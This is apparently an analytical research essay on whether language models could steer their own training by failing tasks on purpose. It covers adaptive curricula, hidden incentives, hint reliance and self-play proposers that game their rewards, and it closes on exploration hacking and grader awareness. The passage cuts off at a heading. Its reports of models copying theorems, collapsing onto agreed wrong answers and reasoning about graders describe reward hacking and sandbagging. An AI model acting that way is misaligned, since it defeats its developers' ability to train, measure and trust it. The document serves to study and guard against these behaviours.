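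## When would a model gain by steering its own curriculum?

An Alignment Forum post, *non myopia stories*, points out that a language model in an adaptive curriculum might improve its overall performance by doing worse early on so that it gets easier documents later. Whether the model would gain depends on how much easier the later documents are and whether training counts the later rewards toward the earlier failure.

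### A worked example

Suppose a model can solve the task in front of it. If it succeeds, it earns 1, and every later task is hard, with an average reward of 0.3. If it fails, it earns 0, and every later task is easy, with an average reward of 0.9. These are the totals if training counts all tasks equally:

| Later tasks counted | Succeed now | Fail now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
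| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

By failing a task, the model loses 1 now and gains 0.6 on each later task. Failing is a net loss if only the current task counts, but a net gain if all tasks count equally and at least two more follow.

Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In an endless sequence of tasks, failing pays when

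$$0.6\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{0.6\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 1$$

which means $\gamma > 0.625$. More generally, if failing costs $c$ now and gains $g$ on each later task, the threshold is $c/(c+g)$. If easy tasks paid only 0.1 more than hard ones, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.91.

The example is generous to the model that fails, because a single failure makes its tasks easier forever.

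### Does failure bring easier tasks?

Several published methods adjust training difficulty based on performance. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each math problem a difficulty score and trains the model on the problems closest to a target difficulty. The target rises when the average reward is above 0.5 and falls when it is below. In *MAESTRO* (2025), a language model runs the curriculum, and difficulty also rises after performance improves and falls after it drops, with about 80 changes over 200 episodes.

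*RLAnything* (2026) changes the tasks themselves. When an agent failed every attempt at a computer task, a reward model identified two mistakes, and the system rewrote the task to include tips about them. When another agent kept succeeding at finding an object in a text game, the system substituted an object that appears less often.

Other curricula, like SwS, respond to failure by assigning more tasks of the kind the model failed. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, reserves part of each batch for the kinds of application where the agent has recently done badly. The agent could benefit only by failing on purpose in an area where it is already strong to get more of those tasks, and the extra tasks would stop soon after it began succeeding again. A limit on extra tasks from any one area further reduces the possible gain.

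### Why easier tasks may be worth nothing

GRPO removes most of the benefit of easy tasks. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) explains that it measures each reward against the average for the same task. The advantages across a group of attempts at one task therefore add up to zero, whether the task is easy or hard. A model that moves to tasks it solves 90% of the time gets more reward, but its total advantage doesn't increase.

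The early failure also gets no credit for the easier tasks that follow, because those tasks belong to other groups. Suppose a model attempts a task it can solve in eight rollouts and fails one on purpose. The average reward is 0.875, so the failure has an advantage of −0.875 and each success has an advantage of +0.125. The update makes deliberate failure less likely. Similarly, an examinee gains very little by failing on purpose in an adaptive test when the score fully accounts for difficulty.

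A curriculum that holds the solve rate near a fixed target weakens the incentive in another way. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for each of its training environments. Leaving out the upper and lower limits on difficulty, and using a target of 0.5, the rule is

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + b\,(a_t - 0.5)$$

where $d_t$ is the difficulty at step $t$, $a_t$ is the share of attempts that succeed, and $b$ sets the size of the changes. Adding this up over $T$ steps and rearranging gives

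$$\sum_t a_t = 0.5\,T + \frac{d_{\text{end}} - d_{\text{start}}}{b}$$

So the total success over the period depends only on where the difficulty ends up. With $b = 1$, a model that finishes 100 steps at its starting difficulty has a total of 50. One that finishes two levels higher has 52, and one that finishes two levels lower has 48. Under this rule, a model can't get easier tasks without giving up at least as much success as it gains from them.

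The result is exact only for this simple rule. It holds approximately for Shi and colleagues' method, which limits the size of each change. The design curriculum also suspends an environment for a while after five steps without a success, so a model could get rid of tasks by failing them. That would raise its reward only if the remaining environments gave more reward, and the same rule pushes their success rates toward 50% too.

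Trainers choose targets near 50% because these targets help models learn, and the protection against steering is a side effect. Shi and colleagues got their best results with a target of 0.5, and *DISCOVER* (2025) found about the same for agents choosing their own goals.

### Incentives that training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a more general version of this problem, in which a learner can do better by changing its own future inputs. Its main example is a news recommender whose score depends on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning to predict better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict, for instance by driving away unpredictable users. A model that fails in order to get easier tasks would likewise be changing its future inputs to improve its score.

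They distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it:

- An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's performance.
- It is *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- The learner *pursues* it if it actually behaves that way, which it may not do if the behavior is too hard to learn.

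In the worked example, the model has an incentive to fail if the sequence of attempts is long enough, but it should not learn to respond to that incentive if training credits each attempt only with its own reward.

Krueger and colleagues built two small "unit test" environments to check whether a training method keeps such an incentive hidden. In one, the learner predicts two targets that vary randomly around zero, so the best guess is always zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one target, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. The bad guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes such guesses.

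The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more on the current move and 1 less on the next. A learner should cooperate if it values the next move more than half as much as the current one. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so a learner that considers only the current move's reward, as intended, should defect, and one that mostly cooperates fails the test.

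### When the tests fail

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The results changed when the researchers added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, PBT ranks the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often sacrificed present reward for future reward, although the reward had not changed.

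PBT may produce cooperation partly because it selects over a longer period than the learner's own updates cover. That can't be the full explanation, because PBT produced cooperation even when it ranked the learners after every move. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also selects on a correlation between a learner's successive moves. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −½.

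*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* gives an example in its appendix in which one of five cooperators switches to defecting. The defector earns ½, and population-based training (PBT) replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it. The copy also earns ½ on its first move, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original now earns −½. One move later, both defectors earn −½, less than the 0 earned by each of the three remaining cooperators.

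The researchers tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced PBT with an outer loop that maximized total reward over several moves, learners cooperated only if the loop covered more than one move. To test the correlation on its own, they used Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward that follows each action. When the learner started with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round in which it had just cooperated, it ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

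The learner in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number that set its chance of defecting, so it could not have planned anything. Selection alone produced behavior that looks farsighted. A commenter on *non myopia stories* similarly points out that copying the best performers spreads whatever behavior did well, whether or not it involved predicting the results of each action. So if an outer loop taught a language model to fail early tasks, the model could be exploiting its training without having planned to.

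### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. With ten learners and ten copies, each learner makes one move in a copy, then moves to the next. If it cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, which PBT ranks against it.

This reduced the undesirable behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests. The main exception was in small populations with very frequent selection. Ten learners with selection after every move still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

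Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. Showing an article to a type of user made them more interested in its topic, and more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked it. The researchers built in these effects, so some change in the audience was inevitable, and they tested whether PBT would increase it. Over 20 trials, PBT improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

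Stronger learners exploited the effect more. Above about 60% accuracy, PBT changed the audience more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, and at low accuracies it changed the audience less. Context swapping didn't significantly affect the change under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues believe context swapping doesn't suit this environment, because its copies drift apart until a good recommendation in one is a bad one in another.

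Adaptive curricula would probably have the same problem. Two models of different ability soon need different tasks, so swapping their contexts would give each model tasks chosen for the other. Context swapping is likely to be less useful the more closely a curriculum adapts to its learner.

### Which current practices might reveal the incentive?

Krueger and colleagues used very small learners, and nobody in these studies tested whether a language model fails tasks to get easier ones. We can therefore only infer how their results apply to current training. The main thing to look for is any procedure that gives a behavior credit for its effects on later tasks.

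*Mismatch Matters* (2026) suggests what can happen when a model's behavior affects its training and gets credit for that effect within a single response. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and a teacher model predicts each next token from what the student has written so far. Training reduces the difference between the two models' predictions. The paper found that when the student repeats itself, the teacher starts to predict the repetition too, so the measured difference shrinks without any improvement in reasoning. In a controlled test, 16 repetitions reduced the difference by a factor of 63. *Mismatch Matters* conjectures that training produces the repetition because it lowers this measure. The repetition changes the signal the student learns from, but not the tasks it gets later.

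#### Choosing among trained models

Suppose a developer trains eight versions of a model, each with its own curriculum, and keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) with the highest average reward on the tasks it was trained on. A version that was given easier tasks because it failed harder ones would have an advantage, much as it would under PBT. Comparing the versions on a held-out test would remove that advantage, and keeping every version near a 50% solve rate would remove most of it.

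This kind of selection is much weaker than PBT, which may rank and copy its learners thousands of times. Choosing one of eight checkpoints amounts to only three yes-or-no decisions. *non myopia stories* treats engineers' adjustments to training as a similar weak outer loop and says it is unclear whether they select strongly enough to matter.

Some reinforcement learning researchers use PBT itself. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* that PBT's frequent rankings can favor short-term improvement. This should work against a strategy that gives up reward at first, but in the unit tests, short intervals between rankings made learners more likely to sacrifice present reward. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger in a language model's curriculum.

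#### Long episodes

GRPO's protection depends on every rollout in a group facing the same task. If a rollout contained several tasks, and each result affected the next task, GRPO would compare task sequences of different difficulty. In the worked example with three tasks, rollouts that succeed on the first task average a total reward of 1.6, and rollouts that fail it average 1.8. If half the group failed the first task, those rollouts would have an average advantage of +0.1, and training would reinforce failing it.

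Researchers already train agents on sequences of attempts, but in the following methods the agent repeats one task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on up to three attempts and credits earlier attempts with later rewards, using a discount factor of 0.6. A success ends the sequence, so failing on purpose can at best replace a reward of 1 now with one worth 0.6. Even if the tasks got easier after a failure, failing on purpose would be a poor choice in the three-task example at this discount factor, because it would earn a total of 0.86, against 1.29 for not doing so.

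Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, go further and reward each attempt for its improvement over the previous one. If the three results are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the total is

$$r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) + (r_3 - r_2) = r_3$$

so only the last attempt counts, and the agent has no direct incentive to succeed on the first two. On Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, it solved 40.6% of the puzzles on its first attempt and had solved 77.3% at least once by the end. That isn't evidence of deliberate failure. The agent may have been exploring, and a count of puzzles solved at least once can only go up. But if a developer combined this reward with tasks that became easier after a failure, failing early would cost nothing.

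*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) comes closer to that combination. It trains agents over "lifetimes" of several episodes and chooses goals of intermediate difficulty, judged by how often the agent succeeds in a lifetime's last episodes. But the goal stays the same throughout a lifetime, so easier goals could come only in later ones. Training would reveal the incentive only if it credited behavior in one lifetime with rewards from the next.

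#### Memory across tasks

Memory would make a plan easier for a model to follow. But memory alone doesn't give the model credit for later tasks, so it wouldn't make GRPO reward an early failure.

Training the notes could also create a link between tasks. Jiang and colleagues have the agent write a reflection after each attempt and train that reflection on the reward from the next attempt. When the task stays the same, this encourages useful advice. If the next task depended on something the agent wrote, such as an account of what it found difficult, the same reward could encourage it to understate its ability.

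#### Shared weights

In self-play, the solver's failures can increase the proposer's reward. But under the difficulty reward in Absolute Zero, a model that plays both roles gains nothing overall by deliberately failing as solver. For any task with both successes and failures, a solve rate of $\hat p$ earns the solver an average of $\hat p$ and the proposer $1 - \hat p$, so the total is always 1.

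Under Explorer-Zero's formula, a cooperating pair of roles would earn more if the solver failed half its attempts at tasks it could always complete. Ignoring partial credit, the two roles earn a total of 1 on a task the solver always completes and 1.5 on one it completes half the time.

The training procedure does not expose the solver to this incentive. Liu and colleagues start the proposer and solver as copies of the same model and train them in turn. While training the proposer, they use the solver's attempts only to estimate the solve rate. The solver then makes new attempts for its own training, so it gets no credit for failures that helped the proposer.

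*Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a setup in which GRPO updates the two roles jointly. Even there, a deliberate failure gets a negative advantage if training compares the solver's attempts only with one another. Shared weights would be riskier if a developer added the two rewards together or selected checkpoints by their sum.

The proposer has a much more direct incentive, since its reward depends on the tasks it chooses. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues mathematically that a sufficiently intelligent proposer has several winning strategies that teach the solver nothing useful. The difficulty rewards it analyzes are highest at a single solve rate, which a proposer can reach with useless tasks. For example, it could write programs whose output is effectively a coin flip, which the solver would guess correctly half the time.

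### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied a human version of this incentive for decades. According to Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, it was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning. A factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one in later years, so its manager had a reason to hold back. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) modeled the manager's problem as a tradeoff between higher rewards now and more ambitious targets later. The worked example has the same tradeoff, with harder tasks in place of higher targets.

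People sometimes respond strongly to this incentive. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment, although labor market competition nearly eliminated them. A model in training has no obvious equivalent of a rival employer.

In a real workplace, the effect almost disappeared. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,294 new workers at a warehouse that paid bonuses for working faster than a target rate. For three weeks, everyone faced the same targets. Half the workers knew that their speed in those weeks would count for half of their next target, so going faster by ten items an hour would raise it by five. The other half knew their next targets would not depend on their own speed.

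The researchers' model predicted that the first group would slow down by at least 5.5% if workers fully understood the scheme. They slowed down by 0.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Workers at the same warehouse did respond to simpler incentives. Bonuses with fixed targets had raised output by about 12.5%. A second experiment gave 1,447 workers ten months to learn, and the slowdown was still only about 1%.

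In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was present but the workers hardly pursued it, mainly, it seems, because they didn't notice it. Warehouse workers did an online task under a similar scheme, and only 19% mentioned the effect on later pay when asked for the best strategy. In a simplified version, 44% mentioned it, and their effort came very close to the model's prediction for fully rational workers.

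A curriculum's effect on later reward is probably at least as hard to detect from a single rollout. Describing the curriculum's rule plainly in the prompt would make deliberate gaming much easier. Unplanned exploitation doesn't require a model to detect anything, so an obscure rule offers little protection if the training procedure rewards early failure.

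## Do models already exploit hints and generated tasks?

A model can game its training without influencing its later tasks. It can rely on a hint to solve the current task or, as a proposer, write tasks that earn reward without teaching the solver anything useful. Researchers have seen proposers do this in several experiments. The evidence that solvers come to depend on hints is less direct, because it consists mostly of test scores.

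### Why training adds hints

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it fails in every rollout, and hints are meant for these problems. If a hint in the prompt leads to even one success, the update can reinforce that success.

But the update reinforces correct answers the model gives when it sees both the problem and the hint, and after training it will see only the problem. The Cognitive Tutors withhold mastery credit when a student asks for a hint first, but the methods below normally give a correct answer full reward with or without a hint.

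HiLL, the hint-writing method of Xia and colleagues, trains one model to write hints and another, the reasoner, to solve problems:

1. The reasoner attempts a problem eight times. If any attempt succeeds, it trains on those attempts and gets no hint.
2. If all eight fail, the hint writer sees the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints.
3. A hint that gives away the final answer or a key calculation gets a penalty. The reasoner tries the problem eight more times with each remaining hint.
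4. A program scores the hints. The reasoner trains on its attempts with the best one, and the hint writer trains on all four scores.

### Hint reliance

A hint for solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 might suggest factoring the left-hand side, which leaves the factoring to the model, or it might give the factored form, (x − 2)(x − 3).

To measure this difference, Xia and colleagues compare how likely the model is to produce the same rollout with and without the hint. For a problem $q$, a hint $h$ and a rollout $y$, the hint reliance is

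$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q, h) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)$$

A reliance of 0 means the hint did not change the rollout's probability. A reliance of 1 means the hint made the rollout about 2.7 times as likely, and a reliance of 4 means about 55 times as likely.

Let $\rho$ now stand for the average reliance of the correct hinted rollouts, $p_h$ for the solve rate with the hint, and $p$ for the solve rate without it. Xia and colleagues prove that

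$$p \ge p_h \, e^{-\rho}$$

The proof is short. The probability of a particular correct rollout is the solve rate multiplied by that rollout's share of all correct rollouts. Taking logarithms and averaging over the correct hinted rollouts gives

$$\rho = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D$$

where $D$ measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions (it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative). So $\rho$ is at least $\log(p_h/p)$, and rearranging gives the bound.

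Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time with a hint. If its reliance is 1, it must solve the problem at least 22% of the time without the hint. If its reliance is 4, that minimum falls to 1%.

High reliance doesn't prove that the model can't solve the problem without the hint. The hint may have steered it toward an unfamiliar method when it could have solved the problem another way, which would make $D$ large. High reliance is also unavoidable when a model needs a lot of help with a very hard problem. If it solves a problem 1% of the time unaided, any hint that raises this to 60% has a reliance of at least log 60, or about 4.1.

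The bound also describes the model before the update, so it doesn't guarantee that training on hinted rollouts will improve unhinted performance. And HiLL trains on a different quantity, the reliance per token. It multiplies a hint's chance of producing a mixed group by

$$e^{-\hat\rho/0.3}$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the average reliance per token, or zero if that average is negative. This factor halves a hint's score when $\hat\rho$ reaches about 0.21. For a 500-token solution, that is a total reliance of 104, at which the bound guarantees practically nothing. The bound is a reason to prefer low reliance, but it doesn't certify the hints that HiLL selects.

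### Results with HiLL

Xia and colleagues tested the reasoners without hints on six sets of math problems. These are the average accuracies:

| Training | Llama model, 3 billion parameters | Qwen model, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Full HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Hints helped even without the reliance penalty, and the penalty added another 0.9 to 1.5 points. Hint reliance climbed steadily during training without the penalty but stayed low with it.

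The climb probably came at least partly from the hint writer. One problem asks for the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. With the penalty, the hint writer suggested in 18 words expressing the intersection using a parameter and then eliminating it, and the reasoner succeeded once in eight attempts. Without the penalty, the hint writer set up the coordinates and laid out the steps in 108 words, and the reasoner succeeded three times. At those solve rates, the chance of a mixed group, with both successes and failures, is 66% for the short hint and 98% for the long one. Rewarding only mixed groups therefore encourages the hint writer to work out more of the solution for the reasoner. The reasoner may also have learned to rely more on hints, but the reliance curve doesn't separate the two effects.

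Another of the paper's examples suggests that the penalty doesn't stop every leak. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is 25. Full HiLL's hint includes "just above 25", which nearly gives the answer away. Reliance per token may miss this kind of leak, because one leaked number should make only a few tokens of a long solution much more likely. The reasoner succeeded in only one of eight attempts, so it made little use of the leak here.

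### Delaying and withdrawing hints

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the timing of hints matters. The method gives no hints for the first 15% of training, because many early failures come from unfamiliar answer formats and other difficulties that the model soon overcomes alone. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, the program offers the key concept, then a plan, then a concrete calculation. It reveals each hint in small pieces and stops as soon as the model succeeds.

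A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.9% with the full method. Giving hints from the beginning lowered that average by 9.2%, to about 46.2%, barely above the 45.2% for GRPO without hints. Skipping straight to the most concrete hints lowered the average to 48.4%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 9.2% drop to hint dependency, which is plausible, but they infer it from test scores. The drop could also have occurred because early hints replaced unaided practice on problems the model was about to solve anyway. The averages are also fairly noisy, since two of the seven tests have only 30 questions each, and a single answer on one of them moves the average by about half a point. Xia and colleagues, using different training data, found that Scaf-GRPO did no better than ordinary GRPO.

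The Scaf-GRPO experiments also gave some evidence against lasting dependence on hints. During the first 300 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from needing a hint to succeeding without one 2,670 times. Ordinary GRPO led to 1,123 moves from complete failure to success, which is a similar measure but not the same one.

*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes PieceHint, a method that withdraws hints gradually. A stronger model divides a worked solution into pieces and rates how important each one is. The hardest problems start with the most pieces. After the learner has practiced a problem a set number of times, the program removes the least important remaining piece, and it repeats this until none are left.

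When hints were withdrawn in this way, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.6% on tests without hints. When it kept its hints throughout training, it averaged 60.8%, still well above its starting score of 55.5%. Large hints led to lower averages, with 60.4% when the model was shown the first quarter of each solution and 56.5% when it was shown the first half.

In other experiments, hints could help even when the model later had to work alone. *QuestA* (2025) trained a small model with partial solutions in its prompts and tested it without them. It averaged 63.3%, compared with 60.4% for a model that trained on the same problems without hints. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), averages ranged from 54.9% to 58.3% with various kinds of hint, compared with 54.1% without hints. So when models do come to depend on hints, they usually seem to improve less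 rather than lose ability.

### Is this hint abuse?

A student who clicks through to the bottom-out hint and a model that relies on its hints can both end up with right answers they couldn't produce alone. But the student chose to click, while in HiLL and Scaf-GRPO the program inserts a hint after the model has failed every attempt. The model therefore isn't abusing the hint system, even if it learns nothing.

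A model could in principle get more hints by failing on purpose, but the training update doesn't credit those failures for the hinted successes that follow. PieceHint goes further by removing hints based on how often the model has practiced a problem, so the model can't keep them by continuing to fail.

An experiment in which the model could ask for help would be a closer match. Researchers could reward correct answers, let the model request a hint at any point, and separately measure which problems it can solve unaided. If it started requesting hints on problems it could already solve, that would look much more like hint abuse. Subtracting a small amount of reward for each hint would then show whether the habit depends on hints carrying no penalty. Requests on problems the model can't solve would be harder to interpret, because asking for help is often the right thing to do.

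### Proposers that exploit their rewards

Self-play provides clearer examples of exploitation, mostly by the proposer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a proposer rewarded only when the solver fails will drift toward unsolvable noise, while one rewarded only when the solver succeeds will write trivial tasks. Difficulty rewards like Absolute Zero's avoid both extremes, but a proposer can exploit them too.

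In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a solver on 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. For each theorem still unsolved, a proposer wrote an easier, related one. The proposer received the same reward as in Absolute Zero, except that it got none for the easiest 30% of problems in each batch.

Over a long training run, the proposer learned to write convoluted problems. More than 80% of them ended in several statements joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and the problems' conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver had more problems it could train on, but they didn't help it solve more of the original theorems.

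To fix this, the researchers added a Guide, a copy of the starting model that scored each problem for relevance and clarity. The Guide kept the problems close to normal in form and raised the solve rate the researchers projected for very long training from 65.5% to 67.1%. That gain is small, given that they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, so the solver had lost fairly little even though the proposer had badly distorted the problems. The researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after inspecting problems from a trial run, so it screened for flaws they had already noticed.

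*CompassPlay* found a simpler trick in its own Lean experiment, where the proposer copied existing theorems. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a new one. It earned more reward if training on the new proof would change the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on the old proof, and copying is the easiest way to achieve this. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under an ordinary difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1% by the 40th round.

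*CompassPlay* multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differed from the old one, which kept copying below 0.5% from the 60th round onward. Copying had again done limited damage. Averaged over much of training, the version that copied solved about 3 more target theorems than the version with the difficulty reward, and the corrected version solved about 14 more than the difficulty version. The paper ran each version only once, so the difference in copying is far more convincing than these small differences in theorems solved.

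This is similar to students choosing to work on material they have already memorized. The proposer controls what the solver practices, and it learned to earn reward by assigning old work. Its reward alone is enough to explain this behavior, though, and unlike a student, it wasn't avoiding effort.

### Filtering tasks or changing rewards

*Survive or Collapse* tested whether self-play depends more on which tasks enter training or on how the system rewards the answers. One model both wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice, while other runs admitted almost anything.

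The experiment used a very simple programming language in which every valid program has exactly one output. It rewarded the solver either for predicting that output or for agreement among its attempts. Under the agreement reward, each of 16 attempts earned the share of attempts that gave the same answer, right or wrong.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
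|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Below 1% | 18–38% |

Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the simple language. (The ranges cover different rewards for the proposer.)

Without the filter, the solver in the Python runs learned to exploit the agreement reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum while its accuracy was close to zero. A teacher who graded by majority vote would give students the same incentive.

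The solver with the true-output reward failed for a different reason. Its training data filled with Python programs whose output could change from one run to the next, so the reward stopped being informative. In the simple language, where this can't happen, its accuracy stayed close to its starting level. The failure was therefore a data problem and isn't evidence that the solver was gaming anything. The proposer may have contributed, because it got the highest reward for tasks that the solver always got wrong, including impossible ones.

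*Survive or Collapse* concludes that filtering matters more than the choice of reward. That holds for its Python experiments, but the Lean experiments suggest a limit. Lean checked every proof there, but the proposers still wrote copies and convoluted problems, because a validity check doesn't measure whether a task is worth practicing.

The experiment also tested filters that let some invalid programs through. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its test accuracy barely changed. When 40% got through, accuracy on new tasks of the kind it had trained on fell to 0.4%. A developer who watched only a broader average that included other tasks would have missed this drop, because that average was 33%, about the same as before training.

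A less certain finding is that, with the agreement reward and no filter, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used the outputs the proposer had claimed. *Survive or Collapse* suggests that clear, well-formed tasks make it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on one answer. But in the simple language, the solver was more accurate in the end when the proposer's reward used true outputs (38% compared with 18%).

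### When the solver grows confident

Self-play can also stall without exploitation. When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with a method similar to GRPO, it began to give nearly the same response on every attempt, so it solved most problems either every time or never. Neither outcome earned the proposer any reward, so the proposer stopped learning. This shows that a change in the solver's behavior can shut down its own curriculum, though it isn't gaming because neither role gains from it.

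Confidence is also misleading when the system has no reference answers. R-Zero, a self-play method from 2025, treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the proposer most when about half the attempts match that answer. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) point out that a question to which the solver always gives the same wrong answer looks just like an easy one. They cite the R-Zero paper's finding that the accuracy of these majority answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

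Their alternative also rewards questions on which three solvers disagree. Two of these are the same model at different levels of randomness, and the third is a different model. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose by 1.3 points, while accuracy on grade-school problems fell by 0.6. But the new version had one more round of proposer training than the R-Zero baseline, which could account for some of the gain. The older reward also stayed steady during their single round, so the experiment didn't test whether rewarding disagreement prevents a later loss of signal. Rewarding disagreement could also create a new loophole, because an ambiguous question can divide solvers without being useful practice.

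### Precautions

Some self-play systems include protections against exploits that their designers anticipated. Liu and colleagues' Explorer-Zero discards malformed tasks and tasks whose completion a program can't verify, and gives the proposer no reward for them. The rule is sensible, but it isn't evidence that a proposer had been exploiting such tasks.

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play for open-ended requests such as writing and advice. One model, the proposer, writes a request and a hint. Another model answers the request without the hint, and the proposer's reward depends on how much the hint lowers the probability of that answer. The researchers worried that a proposer might pad its hints to produce a larger shift, so they subtract 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200. A 500-character hint loses 0.09, more than the average score of 0.04 to 0.06 in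 the filtered training data. They also penalize requests that closely resemble others in the same batch. They present both penalties as precautions against exploitation, not as responses to exploitation they had measured.

They also suspect that some of the highest-scoring hints contain the answer, so they train on the lower-scoring half. A model trained on that half averaged 35.0% across the tests, compared with 34.0% for one trained on the upper half. The difference fits their suspicion, but it is small and doesn't show directly that hints were leaking answers. The proposer could also earn reward for a persuasive but wrong hint, since that can make the original answer less likely too. The length penalty doesn't address this problem.

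## Could a model game its training on purpose?

The proposers that copied theorems or wrote convoluted ones didn't need a plan, because their rewards alone can explain what they learned. Deliberate gaming requires more. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, study a close relative of it, in which a model strategically limits what it tries during reinforcement learning in order to influence the result. They list five components, two of which concern reasoning. Combining those two leaves four requirements, each of which depends on the ones before it:

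1. Awareness: the model recognizes that it is in training and that its scores will change its weights.
2. Reasoning: it tends to think about what its actions will lead to, and can work out which ones would serve its aims.
3. Action: it consistently does what it has reasoned it should do.
4. Persistence: it keeps the behavior up while training pushes against it.

To steer a curriculum, a model would also need to know how the diagnosis loop turns its results into later tasks. There is good evidence that models reason about how they are graded, but much less evidence that they reason about how training will change them. None of the studies below tested whether a model would influence its next tasks if given a way to do so.

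### Thinking about the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. They studied o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, during a part of its reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Their main evidence was the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer.

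In tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which it remarked that the task looked like such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no such tests. Metagaming more broadly also rose on difficult engineering tasks. In one environment, it rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't just writing more about everything.

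This awareness was often muddled. The model used "training" and "evaluation" somewhat interchangeably and sometimes guessed wrong about what would earn reward. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. It was confirmed in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

A chain of thought may leave out some of a model's reasoning about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in the model's internal activity, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

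### Measuring reward-seeking

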